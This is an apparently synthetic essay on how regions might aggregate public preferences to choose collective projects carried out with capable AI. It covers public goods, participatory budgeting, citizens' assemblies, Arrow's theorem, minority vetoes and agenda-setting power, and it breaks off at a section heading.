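# Aggregating Public Preferences to Direct Highly Capable AI Toward Collective Projects

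## The decision and why capable AI changes it

A collective project is one that people pay for together and whose results many of them share, such as a flood wall, a programme to develop a drug, or the restoration of a river. In most places elected politicians choose among such projects when they pass a budget. Since the late 1980s a growing number of governments have also involved residents directly, by letting them vote on how to spend part of the money or by choosing a group of them by lot to study a question and make recommendations.

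AI can do a growing share of the skilled work that collective projects need. Where that work becomes cheap, a society can attempt more projects than before, but still not all of them at once. It then has to choose from a longer list and write down its choice in a form that AI systems can follow.

### Why people pay for some things in common

Economists call something a public good if it is impractical to stop people who haven't paid from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves as much for everyone else. A flood wall comes close. It protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to contribute, and protecting one house doesn't reduce the protection of the others.

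It is hard to get people to pay for the wall. Suppose a village has 100 households, and every 400 spent on the wall makes each household better off by 6. If every household pays 400, each gets protection worth 600. But a household gets back only 6 from its own 400, so it does better to keep its money and shelter behind whatever the others build. Economists call this free riding, and if all 100 households reason the same way, nobody builds the wall.

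Taxes solve the payment problem, but a government still has to find out how much people want a flood wall and what they would give up for it. A shopkeeper can learn what people want from what they buy, but nobody buys a flood wall. Paul Samuelson, the economist who set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954, pointed out that people have reason to misstate how much they want such goods. Someone who expects to be taxed in proportion to how much he says he wants the wall will say he wants it less than he does.

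Many collective projects are not public goods in the strict sense. A tutoring service can turn pupils away, and an hour spent with one pupil can't be spent with another. Residents may still want to pay for it together because they think no child should go without tutoring.

### How much expert labour AI saves

The premise that AI widens the range of possible projects depends on its ability to take over the expert work that projects begin with. Before construction of a flood wall starts, hydrologists model the river, engineers compare designs and planners work through the land records. A drug programme starts with years of chemistry. The best-known measure of AI's ability to do such work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

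METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance. METR fits a curve to the results to predict an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. By then, horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human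 Work*, and the technology news outlet The Information reported that the newest models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable of its type. In an early result for physical work, a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), noted that Google had disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the pace of the line. It is therefore hard to judge what the robot would save a car factory, and harder to judge what it would save on a riverbank building site.

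Most work on a public project is less tidy than putting brackets in bins or solving self-contained coding problems. METR acknowledges that its tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, that the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the job, and that its agents do worse as tasks get messier. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, the staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model came close and every model had fallen clearly short a year earlier.

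In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on the research tasks that people at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80% success rate, these tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The shorter figures are probably the better guide for public projects, since planning work on a river looks more like messy office work than a coding test. Even these figures allow a large saving in expert time. An engineer who can hand an AI system fifteen-minute tasks all day, and check the results faster than she could have done the work herself, finishes more designs in a year. The premise requires only that each project take fewer expert hours, not that an AI system could plan a flood wall alone.

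### Whether institutions set the pace

A more serious doubt is whether a shortage of expert hours was ever what held projects up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly it affects society. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

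Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but drugs must also pass clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They disagree with those who expect a superintelligent AI to remove such obstacles, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies. They are equally impatient with people who only point to the obstacles. They want to know whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulation.

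If the bottleneck view is right, society will finish fewer extra projects than enthusiasts expect, but choosing among projects won't necessarily get easier. AI would produce candidate drugs faster than hospitals could test them, and flood-control plans faster than authorities could issue permits. More worked-out proposals would then compete for each trial and each permit, which is a reason to care more about how people choose among them.

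Even if the optimists are right and the institutional delays disappear, land, steel and concrete would stay scarce. A strip of riverbank can hold a concrete wall or a wetland, but hardly both. Computing power also has competing uses, because the chips that run a search for new drugs could be running a tutoring service. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the advocacy group One Project, notes that a few states control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Money might become less scarce if AI's productivity gains funded a public dividend for residents to allocate, as One Project proposes. A bigger budget would pay for more of the projects on the list, but easier planning also makes the list longer, and the budget may not grow faster than the list.

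### Five projects and a budget of 100 million

In a hypothetical example, a region has 100 voters, a budget of 100 million and five candidate projects. The region uses an approval ballot, on which voters mark every project they support.

| Project | Cost (millions) | Voters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Flood defences | 40 | 60 |
| Drug programme | 30 | the same 60 |
| Tutoring service | 30 | the same 60 |
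| River restoration | 25 | 25 others |
| Minority-language archive | 15 | the remaining 15 |

The voters fall into three groups. Sixty people approve only the first three projects, 25 approve only the river restoration, and 15 approve only the archive. No real electorate divides so cleanly, but this division keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

The costs are those that remain after AI agents do their work. The agents have already modelled the floods and screened the chemical compounds, and they will transcribe the recordings for the archive. The region still has to pay for concrete, land, clinical trials, staff time and computing power. All five projects together cost 140 million, so the region cannot fund them all. Which it should leave unfunded depends on the aggregation rule, the fixed procedure that turns many people's votes into one decision.

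### Two procedures already in use

Participatory budgeting lets residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents met in open district assemblies, ranked their needs and elected delegates who worked out an investment plan with the city government. One Project puts the sum at up to $160 million in a single year. Many later versions rely on a ballot instead of assemblies, and the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, follows a typical process. It has $500,000 to spend in its current cycle. Residents submitted ideas until October 11, 2026. Over the winter, volunteers visit sites, consult city staff and turn the ideas into proposals, which the staff check for need, impact, feasibility, cost and legality. Twenty proposals reach the ballot, and in March 2027 all residents aged 12 or over, including noncitizens, may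 vote for up to five. The proposals with the most votes get money in the next annual budget, and work starts from July. In the previous cycle about 70 volunteers cut more than 1,100 ideas down to 20, so whoever controls the shortlist has a great deal of influence before anyone votes.

A mini-public is a small group of people, chosen by lot (a method called sortition) to resemble the population, who study a question and make recommendations. A large one is usually called a citizens' assembly. A government or parliament sets the question and a deadline. The organisers write to thousands of randomly selected households, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept. This lottery uses quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education, so that keen and well-educated volunteers are not overrepresented. The members, often about 100 of them, meet over several weekends. They question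 experts and interest groups, debate in small groups with trained facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. Their report goes to the body that asked for it, which can usually ignore it. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members drawn by lot and a judge as chair. It recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018.

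Participatory budgeting thus takes less time from each person than a mini-public does, but involves many more people. One Project would use assemblies to set goals where values clash, and participatory budgeting to divide money where the people affected can judge the priorities. This scheme comes from an advocate, but it is sensible. The invented region does not fit neatly into it, because a vote between flood defences and a language archive involves both dividing money and a clash of values.

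### Social choice theory and Arrow's theorem

Both procedures end in a count of votes, and social choice theory studies the many ways to count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's subject as problems in which a group must combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences over some alternatives into a compromise. The method is axiomatic, meaning that theorists write down properties a good rule ought to have, then prove which rules have them and which properties no rule can have together.

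The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the most famous result of this kind in 1951. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for the whole group, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. He imposed three conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on where they place some third option C.
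- There is no dictator, that is, no voter whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options no rule meets all of these conditions.

A committee of three shows how the difficulty arises. Ann ranks flood defences first, the drug programme second and the river third. Bilal's order is drug programme, river, flood defences. Chloe's is river, flood defences, drug programme. Two of the three prefer the flood defences to the drug programme, two prefer the drug programme to the river, and two prefer the river to the flood defences. The committee therefore has no first choice, because each project loses a majority vote to one of the others. It can settle the matter by bringing in other information or by letting someone fix the order of the votes, but either method gives up a requirement that seemed reasonable.

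Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, so it does not prove that no vote can be fair. If voters sort projects only into wanted and unwanted, ranking the projects by number of approvals satisfies all three conditions. But most voters have finer preferences than that. Someone who would gladly give up the tutoring service to save the flood defences cannot express this by ticking both. The region also needs to choose a set of projects that fits within 100 million, and a ranking by approvals does not settle what share of the money, if any, the group of 25 and the group of 15 have a claim to.

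### Choosing projects and instructing AI systems

Suppose that the flood defences are among the winners. The agents planning the work still need to know what the sixty people who approved them wanted the defences to achieve, which their ballots don't show. The agents will put the wall in front of the most expensive houses if the goal is to minimise financial damage, but in front of the densest streets if it is to keep as many households dry as possible.

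There are two tasks, choosing the projects and instructing the AI systems that help carry them out. Instructing the systems needs a mandate, which is a written version of the public decision with a goal, a budget, limits, measures of success and conditions for stopping. The mandate has to work alongside the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI models should behave.

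One Project would divide the work here between the public and experts, with its assemblies deciding the goals and a technical body working out the implementation. The two versions of the flood wall are a problem for that division, because the choice between counting money and counting households looks technical but decides whose home floods. Bachmann and colleagues find similar choices throughout the making of AI systems. A training objective, for example, can fix a trade-off between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost, and at present a small number of people usually settle it. The first decision on their list is whether to use an AI system for the purpose at all. The region's voters could well want the tutoring service but not want AI to do the tutoring, in which case the service would cost more than 30 million.

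## Deciding who decides, and what a vote may settle

Before the region's 100 voters can choose among the five projects, someone has to decide that the choice is theirs. The choice could instead stay with the regional government, go to whoever supplies the AI agents, or go to a larger public that includes people who live downstream of the flood defences. Even if the voters get the choice, there are things a majority of them shouldn't be able to settle.

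### Who chooses now

Elected governments still choose most collective projects, but AI companies have begun to choose some too, through their affiliated charities. The biggest of these is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that kept control of OpenAI when the company became a for-profit in October 2025. According to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion in assets at the end, nearly all of it equity in OpenAI or rights to its shares. It gave away about $41 million that year. Its spending has since sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid out.

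In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of five people, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on how its nonprofit should use its money. Over three months the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, and in July it urged the nonprofit to share control over funding. Under its proposals, regional hubs made up of community foundations and grassroots groups would help set funding priorities. The nonprofit would publish its grants and selection criteria, and people who gave their views could see what changed as a result, or why nothing did. Staff who award grants would serve limited terms.

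This is well short of a public vote. The hubs would consist of organisations rather than residents, and the people who control the funding can still overrule an organisation that helps to design priorities. Newsday reported that the recommendations were not binding, so OpenAI didn't have to accept even this much. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for its "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but did not endorse any particular recommendation in its statement.

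Since then, the foundation has picked the fields that receive its grants. In September 2026 it announced more than $125 million for open health datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, gave the classic argument for funding a public good, that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for such data. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. The foundation said community feedback had helped shape those priorities. The grants are unrestricted, so the recipients decide how to spend them, and they needn't use OpenAI's products.

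Other funders similarly let people outside the foundation propose projects, but only after choosing the fields and the total budget themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have set aside $50 million for a scheme in which cities propose ways to improve public services with AI. Humanity AI (2026), another American funder, has offered $10 million for projects in which communities set the agenda within education, work or culture.

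One defence of this is that a foundation can pay for things that voters neglect, such as health datasets, which would probably do badly on a ballot against a new playground. Several funders with different tastes may also make fewer shared mistakes than one electorate. But the defence is weaker for a foundation whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and whose parent project, OpenAI, has written of a transition in which "we collectively decide the path toward the future". The foundation is also supposed to oversee the company that its wealth depends on. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that much of the information needed to judge whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission is not public.

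Americans seem to want more of a say than this. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. This result should be discounted somewhat, because the poll was made for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, and because few people would side with billionaires against the public in any survey. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they care about, so they may want a say without wanting to spend much time using it.

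### When people do better by choosing together

It isn't obvious that the region should choose anything together, since it could instead divide the 100 million equally and let each voter spend a million as they like. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) contains a simple model of when dividing the money would be a mistake. The paper is from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society. The model imagines a million people who each own a galaxy, but the same arithmetic applies to villages.

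Each person can spend their resources on a private good that nobody else cares about, or on a shared good that everybody values a little. Suppose that a person gets a value of 1 from spending everything on the private good, and only 0.001 from each person's worth of resources that goes into the shared good. If they all choose separately, they all buy the private good, and each ends up with a value of 1. If they all put their resources into the shared good instead, each gets

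1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, although nobody has become less selfish. In general, pooling beats separate spending if the number of people, multiplied by the value of the shared good to each person relative to the private one, is greater than 1. For the village flood wall, 100 households each gain 6 from every 400 spent, so the product is 100 × 6/400 = 1.5.

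The villagers wanted to stay dry, whereas Forethought is mainly interested in what it calls moral public goods, which people value for moral reasons. Poverty relief in a distant country is one example. The minority-language archive could be another, if residents who don't speak the language are glad that somebody is recording it.

Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's wellbeing is

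u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what they spend on basic needs, y is what they spend on private projects, and g is the total that everyone spends on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar of basic needs matters less than the one before. A dollar on one's private projects is worth 5 billion times as much as a dollar on the shared good. The spending that follows depends on who controls the money and whether they can act together.

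| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost all of it | nothing |
| 10 billion people, each choosing alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people choosing together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

In the last row, a person who gives up one dollar gets 10 billion dollars' worth of the shared good, because everyone else gives up a dollar too. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her, twice what she would get from a dollar on her own projects. A ruler can't get this return because a ruler has nobody to pool with.

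### Why they don't pool of their own accord

The million people have the same reason to free ride as the village households. If everyone else has contributed, the last person gets 1,000 by contributing too, but 1,000.999 by keeping her resources. Of that, 1 comes from her private good and 999.999 from the others' contributions.

Forethought at first hoped that very capable AI could solve the free-rider problem by making contracts cheap to write and enforce, but later came to doubt this. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to hold back, but a single stubborn or confused person can block it. If 90% of signatures are enough, each person can hope to be in the other 10%. Paying a small bonus to those who signed a contract that fails doesn't help much, since people are tempted to hold back by the chance that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding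 needs a sponsor to top up small donations. Samuelson worried that people would pretend not to care about a shared good. People who can edit their own minds could actually stop caring about it before anyone asks them to pay.

Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely while keeping governments that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. Spreading power without the taxes leads to the result in the middle row of the table, where ten billion free people buy no more of the shared good than one ruler did. Taxes have a drawback that the model leaves out, because it assumes everyone values the same shared good. In the region, the 15 people who want the archive will help to pay for flood defences they didn't approve, and may get no archive.

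### Where the argument for pooling fails

The thousandfold gain depends on what people want, and Forethought acknowledges that it doesn't know what that will be in such a future. People would not need a bargain if they all came to have identical values, because they would spend everything on shared goals anyway, and they would have no reason to pool resources if they had no values in common.

A more realistic problem is that people may spend a fixed share of their money on shared causes whatever the price, so someone who gives away 3% of her income would keep giving 3% however good a bargain pooling offers. Forethought thinks this fits present behaviour fairly well, because people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had assumed rarely spend less on themselves to give it more.

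Spreading power can even leave less for a shared good. Suppose there are 1,000 units to spend, and each person wants one unit of a private good before caring about the shared one. A single ruler would take one unit and leave 999 for the shared good. A hundred people would take 100 and leave 900, unless they valued the shared good enough to pool their units for it instead of meeting their private wants. People can also pool their resources for bad ends. Forethought gives the example of a population that agrees to punish wrongdoers excessively.

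The model therefore gives some support to collective budgets, but it bears more on how large a shared budget should be than on who should divide it. The region has already raised its 100 million, but the fixed-share objection would matter if the region asked its voters to raise 200 million.

### Trade, redistribution and "deep democracy"

Some people would go further than taxes and elections, and propose a "deep democracy" in which highly capable AI responds to everyone's values, including those of people who are regularly outvoted. This idea naturally appeals to people with unusual values. For example, a voter who cares intensely about wild animal suffering loses almost every majority vote and would probably fare no better under a dictator, but would get some of what they want from a system that gave all values some weight.

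Sceptics reply that trade already combines people's wishes in fine detail. Someone who badly wants a thing pays more for it, and no central body has to find out why. Trade gives more weight to the rich, but governments can redistribute money and then let people trade. This seems right for an hour of tutoring and most things that people can buy one at a time. But redistribution and trade still won't get the flood wall built, because a household with a fairer income has just as much reason to let others pay for it.

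The sceptics' other complaint, that the proposal is underspecified, is harder to answer. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should respond to everyone's values, but they will disagree about the rule for doing so. If a voter says that the river matters a thousand times more to her than anything else on the list matters to anyone else, the rule has to set how much extra weight she gets. If she gets none, she loses as before, and if she gets all of it, her neighbours will learn to exaggerate. It is also unclear whose AI would follow the rule, because people will want their own AI agents to pursue their own ends, and companies mostly sell models that do particular jobs for particular customers. Deep democracy is most useful as a criticism of majority voting, which can leave the same group with nothing every time. Fixing that requires a better voting rule, which is a much smaller undertaking than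 an AI system that answers to all of humanity.

### How far the public extends

People may prefer a smaller public, even when a larger one could buy more. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to her own country 100 times as much as benefits to the world. For her, pooling with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much as pooling with all 10 billion people on Earth. This predicts her choice, but it is no reason to think that the other nine billion people have no claim to be heard.

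Democratic theorists commonly argue that a decision should belong to the people it affects. That suggests everyone along the river should have a say in flood defences, whichever side of the regional border they live on. The standard is awkward for the OpenAI Foundation because, if its mission is to benefit all of humanity, most of the people concerned have not been asked. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit acknowledged that AI is a global force, but the organisations it listened to represent Americans, and the $50 million community fund goes to American nonprofits.

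The speed of AI development affects nearly everyone, and the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose letting a worldwide public set it. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) starts from a puzzle. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the leading companies should slow down, and Elon Musk agreed, yet the race went on. American companies say that China will win if they stop, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

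Landemore and Tang think this race is easier to stop than it looks, because it resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. A hare is a smaller meal than a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after one only if he expects the others to desert. In Forethought's model, by contrast, each of the million people did better by holding back even when everyone else contributed. Hunters will stay without being forced if they have good evidence that the others will too.

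Such evidence has to come from someone all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inside, but Landemore and Tang point out that the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which won't reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

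Reassurance can slow the AI race only if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A company or government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent may prefer the lead to any shared slowdown, and then only force or a binding treaty would restrain it. A global assembly would also have no parliament to report to. Ireland's assembly could lead to constitutional change because a parliament had set its question and a referendum could follow. A global assembly of 100 would have about one member for every 80 million people, so most countries would have no member, and their governments could easily dismiss the result. Organisers would also have to recruit in countries where people can't safely disagree with their leaders. An assembly could still be a useful source of public pressure, but it would have much less influence than a body that set the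 pace of AI development.

### Majorities, minorities and consent

Even with the right people voting, some questions shouldn't be on the ballot. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs control how they are governed without overriding one another, from a homogenising kind that identifies the majority's values and imposes them on everyone. His example is a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything that gets built, the Muslims probably won't get their mosque.

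Masley is equally wary of voting on the values of AI models. He thinks such votes would make current models much more conservative, and suspects that many people who call for democratic AI assume the public secretly agrees with them. He quotes DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman on an outside ethics board that Google set up, with nine members and no legal powers. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Campaigners objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Companies that give the public a say will have to tolerate views that many of their staff find offensive.

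Masley is right about the danger, but it doesn't follow that the public should have no say over how an AI system does public work. If the region pays for AI tutors, somebody has to decide which languages they teach in. The 60 voters who approved the tutoring service shouldn't be able to exclude the children of the 15 who want the archive, and neither should the company that supplies the tutors.

One way to limit a majority's power is to require a larger share of the vote. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options a society should regard as acceptable, leaving the choice among them for later. The simplest rule is a threshold, under which an option passes if, say, half the voters approve it. A threshold counts objections without regard to who makes them, so forty scattered voters who mildly dislike an option count as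 much as forty who agree that it is the worst on the list.

Dong and colleagues therefore adapted a rule that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of s people among n voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the list to it.

Suppose the region is considering five designs for its flood defences, one of them a concrete wall along the whole bank. Sixty voters approve the wall, enough to pass it under a simple majority threshold, but the 25 river supporters all reject it and rank it last. To block the wall, they need to prefer more than 75% of the designs to it, and they prefer four out of five, or 80%. The 15 archive supporters couldn't block it, since they would need to prefer more than 85%.

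In tests on survey and simulated data, each rule sometimes failed in the way theory had shown was possible. In one dataset, people ranked four AI answers to ethical questions and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of the 319 cases, the majority threshold passed an answer that a minority was large and united enough to block under the proportional veto. In 52, the proportional veto passed an answer that fewer than half of the people approved. The proportional veto did worse on a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, where the least popular option to pass typically had the approval of only 8% of voters.

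Dong and colleagues prefer a compromise that measures a group against the number of people who approve the option, not against the whole electorate. No option can then pass with less than half the voters behind it, and small groups keep a veto. Both properties held in their tests. The rule can give a small group a lot of power, however. If only 60 people approved the concrete wall, the 15 archive supporters could block it by all ranking it last, because 15 is 25% of 60 and a veto requires more than 20%. If all 85 of the others approved the wall, the 15 could not block it, because 15 is about 18% of 85.

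The analysis assumes that people vote honestly, but a group that wants a veto has a strong incentive to rank its target last. The veto also depends on which other options are on the list. Under the proportional rule, someone who wants the wall could add five designs so bad that the river supporters rank them below it. The river supporters would then prefer only four of the ten designs to the wall, so they would lose their veto.

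The region also should not use any of these rules to decide what to fund. Only 25 people approve the river restoration and only 15 approve the archive, so a majority threshold would eliminate both before the region divided the money. A test of what people will tolerate is too strict for projects whose main problem is that most people don't care about them.

A veto wouldn't save the mosque either. Suppose the town voted on five uses for the land, and the Catholics, who make up 80% of the town, all ranked the mosque last. A group that large needs to prefer only 20% of the options to the mosque to block it, and the Catholics prefer 80%, so they could veto it themselves. Vetoes protect a minority from what others want to do to it, but they don't give it permission to do something of its own. For that it needs a right, which keeps the question off the ballot and lets the minority go to court if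 the town votes anyway.

### Harm to outsiders, and giving the choice to AI

Raising the approval threshold does not protect people who cannot vote. If the flood defences push water into a town downstream, the town will flood even if all 100 of the region's voters approve them. The region could give the townspeople votes or pay them compensation, or a national law could forbid the region to make their floods worse. A law seems the safest of these, since a few dozen extra voters would lose to the region's sixty and compensation arrives after the flood. Masley warns that people also use claims of harm as a pretext for suppressing what they dislike, and he thinks this has happened with data centres. Asking for evidence guards against this. The agents have already modelled the floods, so an independent engineer can check how high the water would rise in the town.

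The voters might also ask an AI system to choose for them. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit wanted a written guarantee that the nonprofit's executive leadership would stay human, arguing that moral authority "cannot be delegated to non-sentient agents". That is a weak reason, because it would no longer apply if an AI system turned out to be sentient, and a sentient system might still choose badly. It matters more whether people can take the power back. The region can safely let its agents decide the order in which to build the sections of a wall, because it can change its mind next year. If it let an AI system set every future budget, with no way to end the arrangement, it would be giving away choices that belong to people who are still too young to vote.

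## Drawing up the list of projects

After a region settles who may vote, it still has to decide what they vote on. Its residents will have suggested far more than five projects, so somebody has to cut the list to five and put a price on each. Even without casting a vote, that person can have a great deal of agenda-setting power, which is political scientists' term for the influence over the result that comes from deciding which options people vote on, in what form and in what order.

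### Choosing the order of votes

In the committee of Ann, Bilal and Chloe, the flood defences beat the drug programme by majority vote, the drug programme beats the river, and the river beats the flood defences. The same cycle occurs if each member stands for a third of a large electorate. Suppose a chair puts two projects to a vote, then puts the winner up against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
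|---|---|---|---|
| Flood defences or drug programme | Flood defences | Flood defences or river | River |
| Drug programme or river | Drug programme | Drug programme or flood defences | Flood defences |
| River or flood defences | River | River or drug programme | Drug programme |

The project that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the preferences can pick the winner.

Voters who know the schedule in advance can vote tactically, but this may not stop the chair from controlling the result. In the first row, Ann can foresee that the flood defences, her favourite, will lose to the river, which she likes least. She does better to vote for the drug programme in the first round, and with Bilal's support it wins both rounds. The chair can foresee this too, and can get the result she wants by choosing a different schedule.

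The chair's power grows when the options are amounts of money. Suppose three equal-sized districts are dividing 100 million, and the voters in each want as much as possible for their own. The chair proposes a series of divisions, and each replaces the current one if a majority prefers it.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
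| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Districts 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 60 | 0 | 40 | Districts 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 99 | Districts 2 and 3 |

Three majority votes take the region from an almost equal split to one in which a single district gets nearly everything. The chair's last proposal could even have given the three districts 0, 1 million and 41 million, leaving 58 million unspent, and districts 2 and 3 would still have voted for it.

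The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this is the normal case in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). He treated policies as points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on flood defences and spending on the river, and assumed that each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. A chain of majority votes then leads from any point to any other, unless some point beats or ties every other, which almost never happens. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. An agenda can even lead to an outcome that everybody likes less than some alternative, as with the 58 million left unspent.

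Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* why real chairs can rarely change the outcome this much. The chair has to know what everyone wants, and voters have to support changes that barely help them, as district 2 does to gain one million. Voters also have to vote without looking ahead. District 1 ended up with nothing, and it would hardly have backed the first two proposals if it had foreseen the third. Parliamentary rules often also require a final vote between the winning proposal and the existing policy. The division of 0, 1 and 99 would lose that vote, because districts 1 and 2 both had more under the existing policy.

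Feld and colleagues also showed that the chair's task is harder the closer the voters come to having a clear centre. They measured this by the size of the smallest circle that touches every median line, a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the circle is small, the chair can reach an extreme result only through a long series of votes that swings back and forth across the space, which few committees would tolerate.

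Most participatory budgeting avoids the problem of order by putting all the projects on one ballot. Which projects are on the ballot and what form they take matter much more there.

### Take it or leave it

A proposer who can make only one offer may still have a lot of power if voters dread the result of refusing it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools. The official proposes a sum, and if voters reject it, they get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

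Suppose the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side of her, wants to spend 40 million. Suppose also that she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection means spending nothing, she faces a shortfall of 40 million from what she wants. She will therefore accept any excess smaller than that, and the official can pass a budget of almost 80. If rejection means spending 20, the shortfall is only 20, and the official can get almost 60. In general, if she wants *m* and the fallback is some smaller amount *q*, the official can pass almost

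2*m* − *q*.

Most voters can therefore be better off if the official may spend something without asking them. Romer and Rosenthal call this result seemingly perverse, but it makes sense because an official who needs approval for every penny can threaten to close the schools. If the fallback is already 40 or more, the official can't get a majority for any increase.

The model assumes that the official knows the voters' preferences and that everyone votes, neither of which is quite true. Still, Oregon provided a good test of its main prediction. School districts there had to hold a vote to spend more than a legal limit, which was based on each district's spending in 1916 and was close to zero for some. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as in the previous year even if voters said no. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that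 this sharply reduced the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

The effect varies with the size of the district. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found that large school districts behaved more like the official in the model, while small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Perhaps officials in small districts find it harder to bluff voters because they meet them in daily life.

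Each project on a participatory budgeting ballot is a small offer of this kind. The region's voters can have flood defences for 40 million or none. If a wall for 25 million would protect most of the same houses, the 60 people who approve the larger one have no way to ask for it. AI agents could cheaply draw up both versions, and the region could put both on the ballot with a rule that it will build at most one.

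### The flying club

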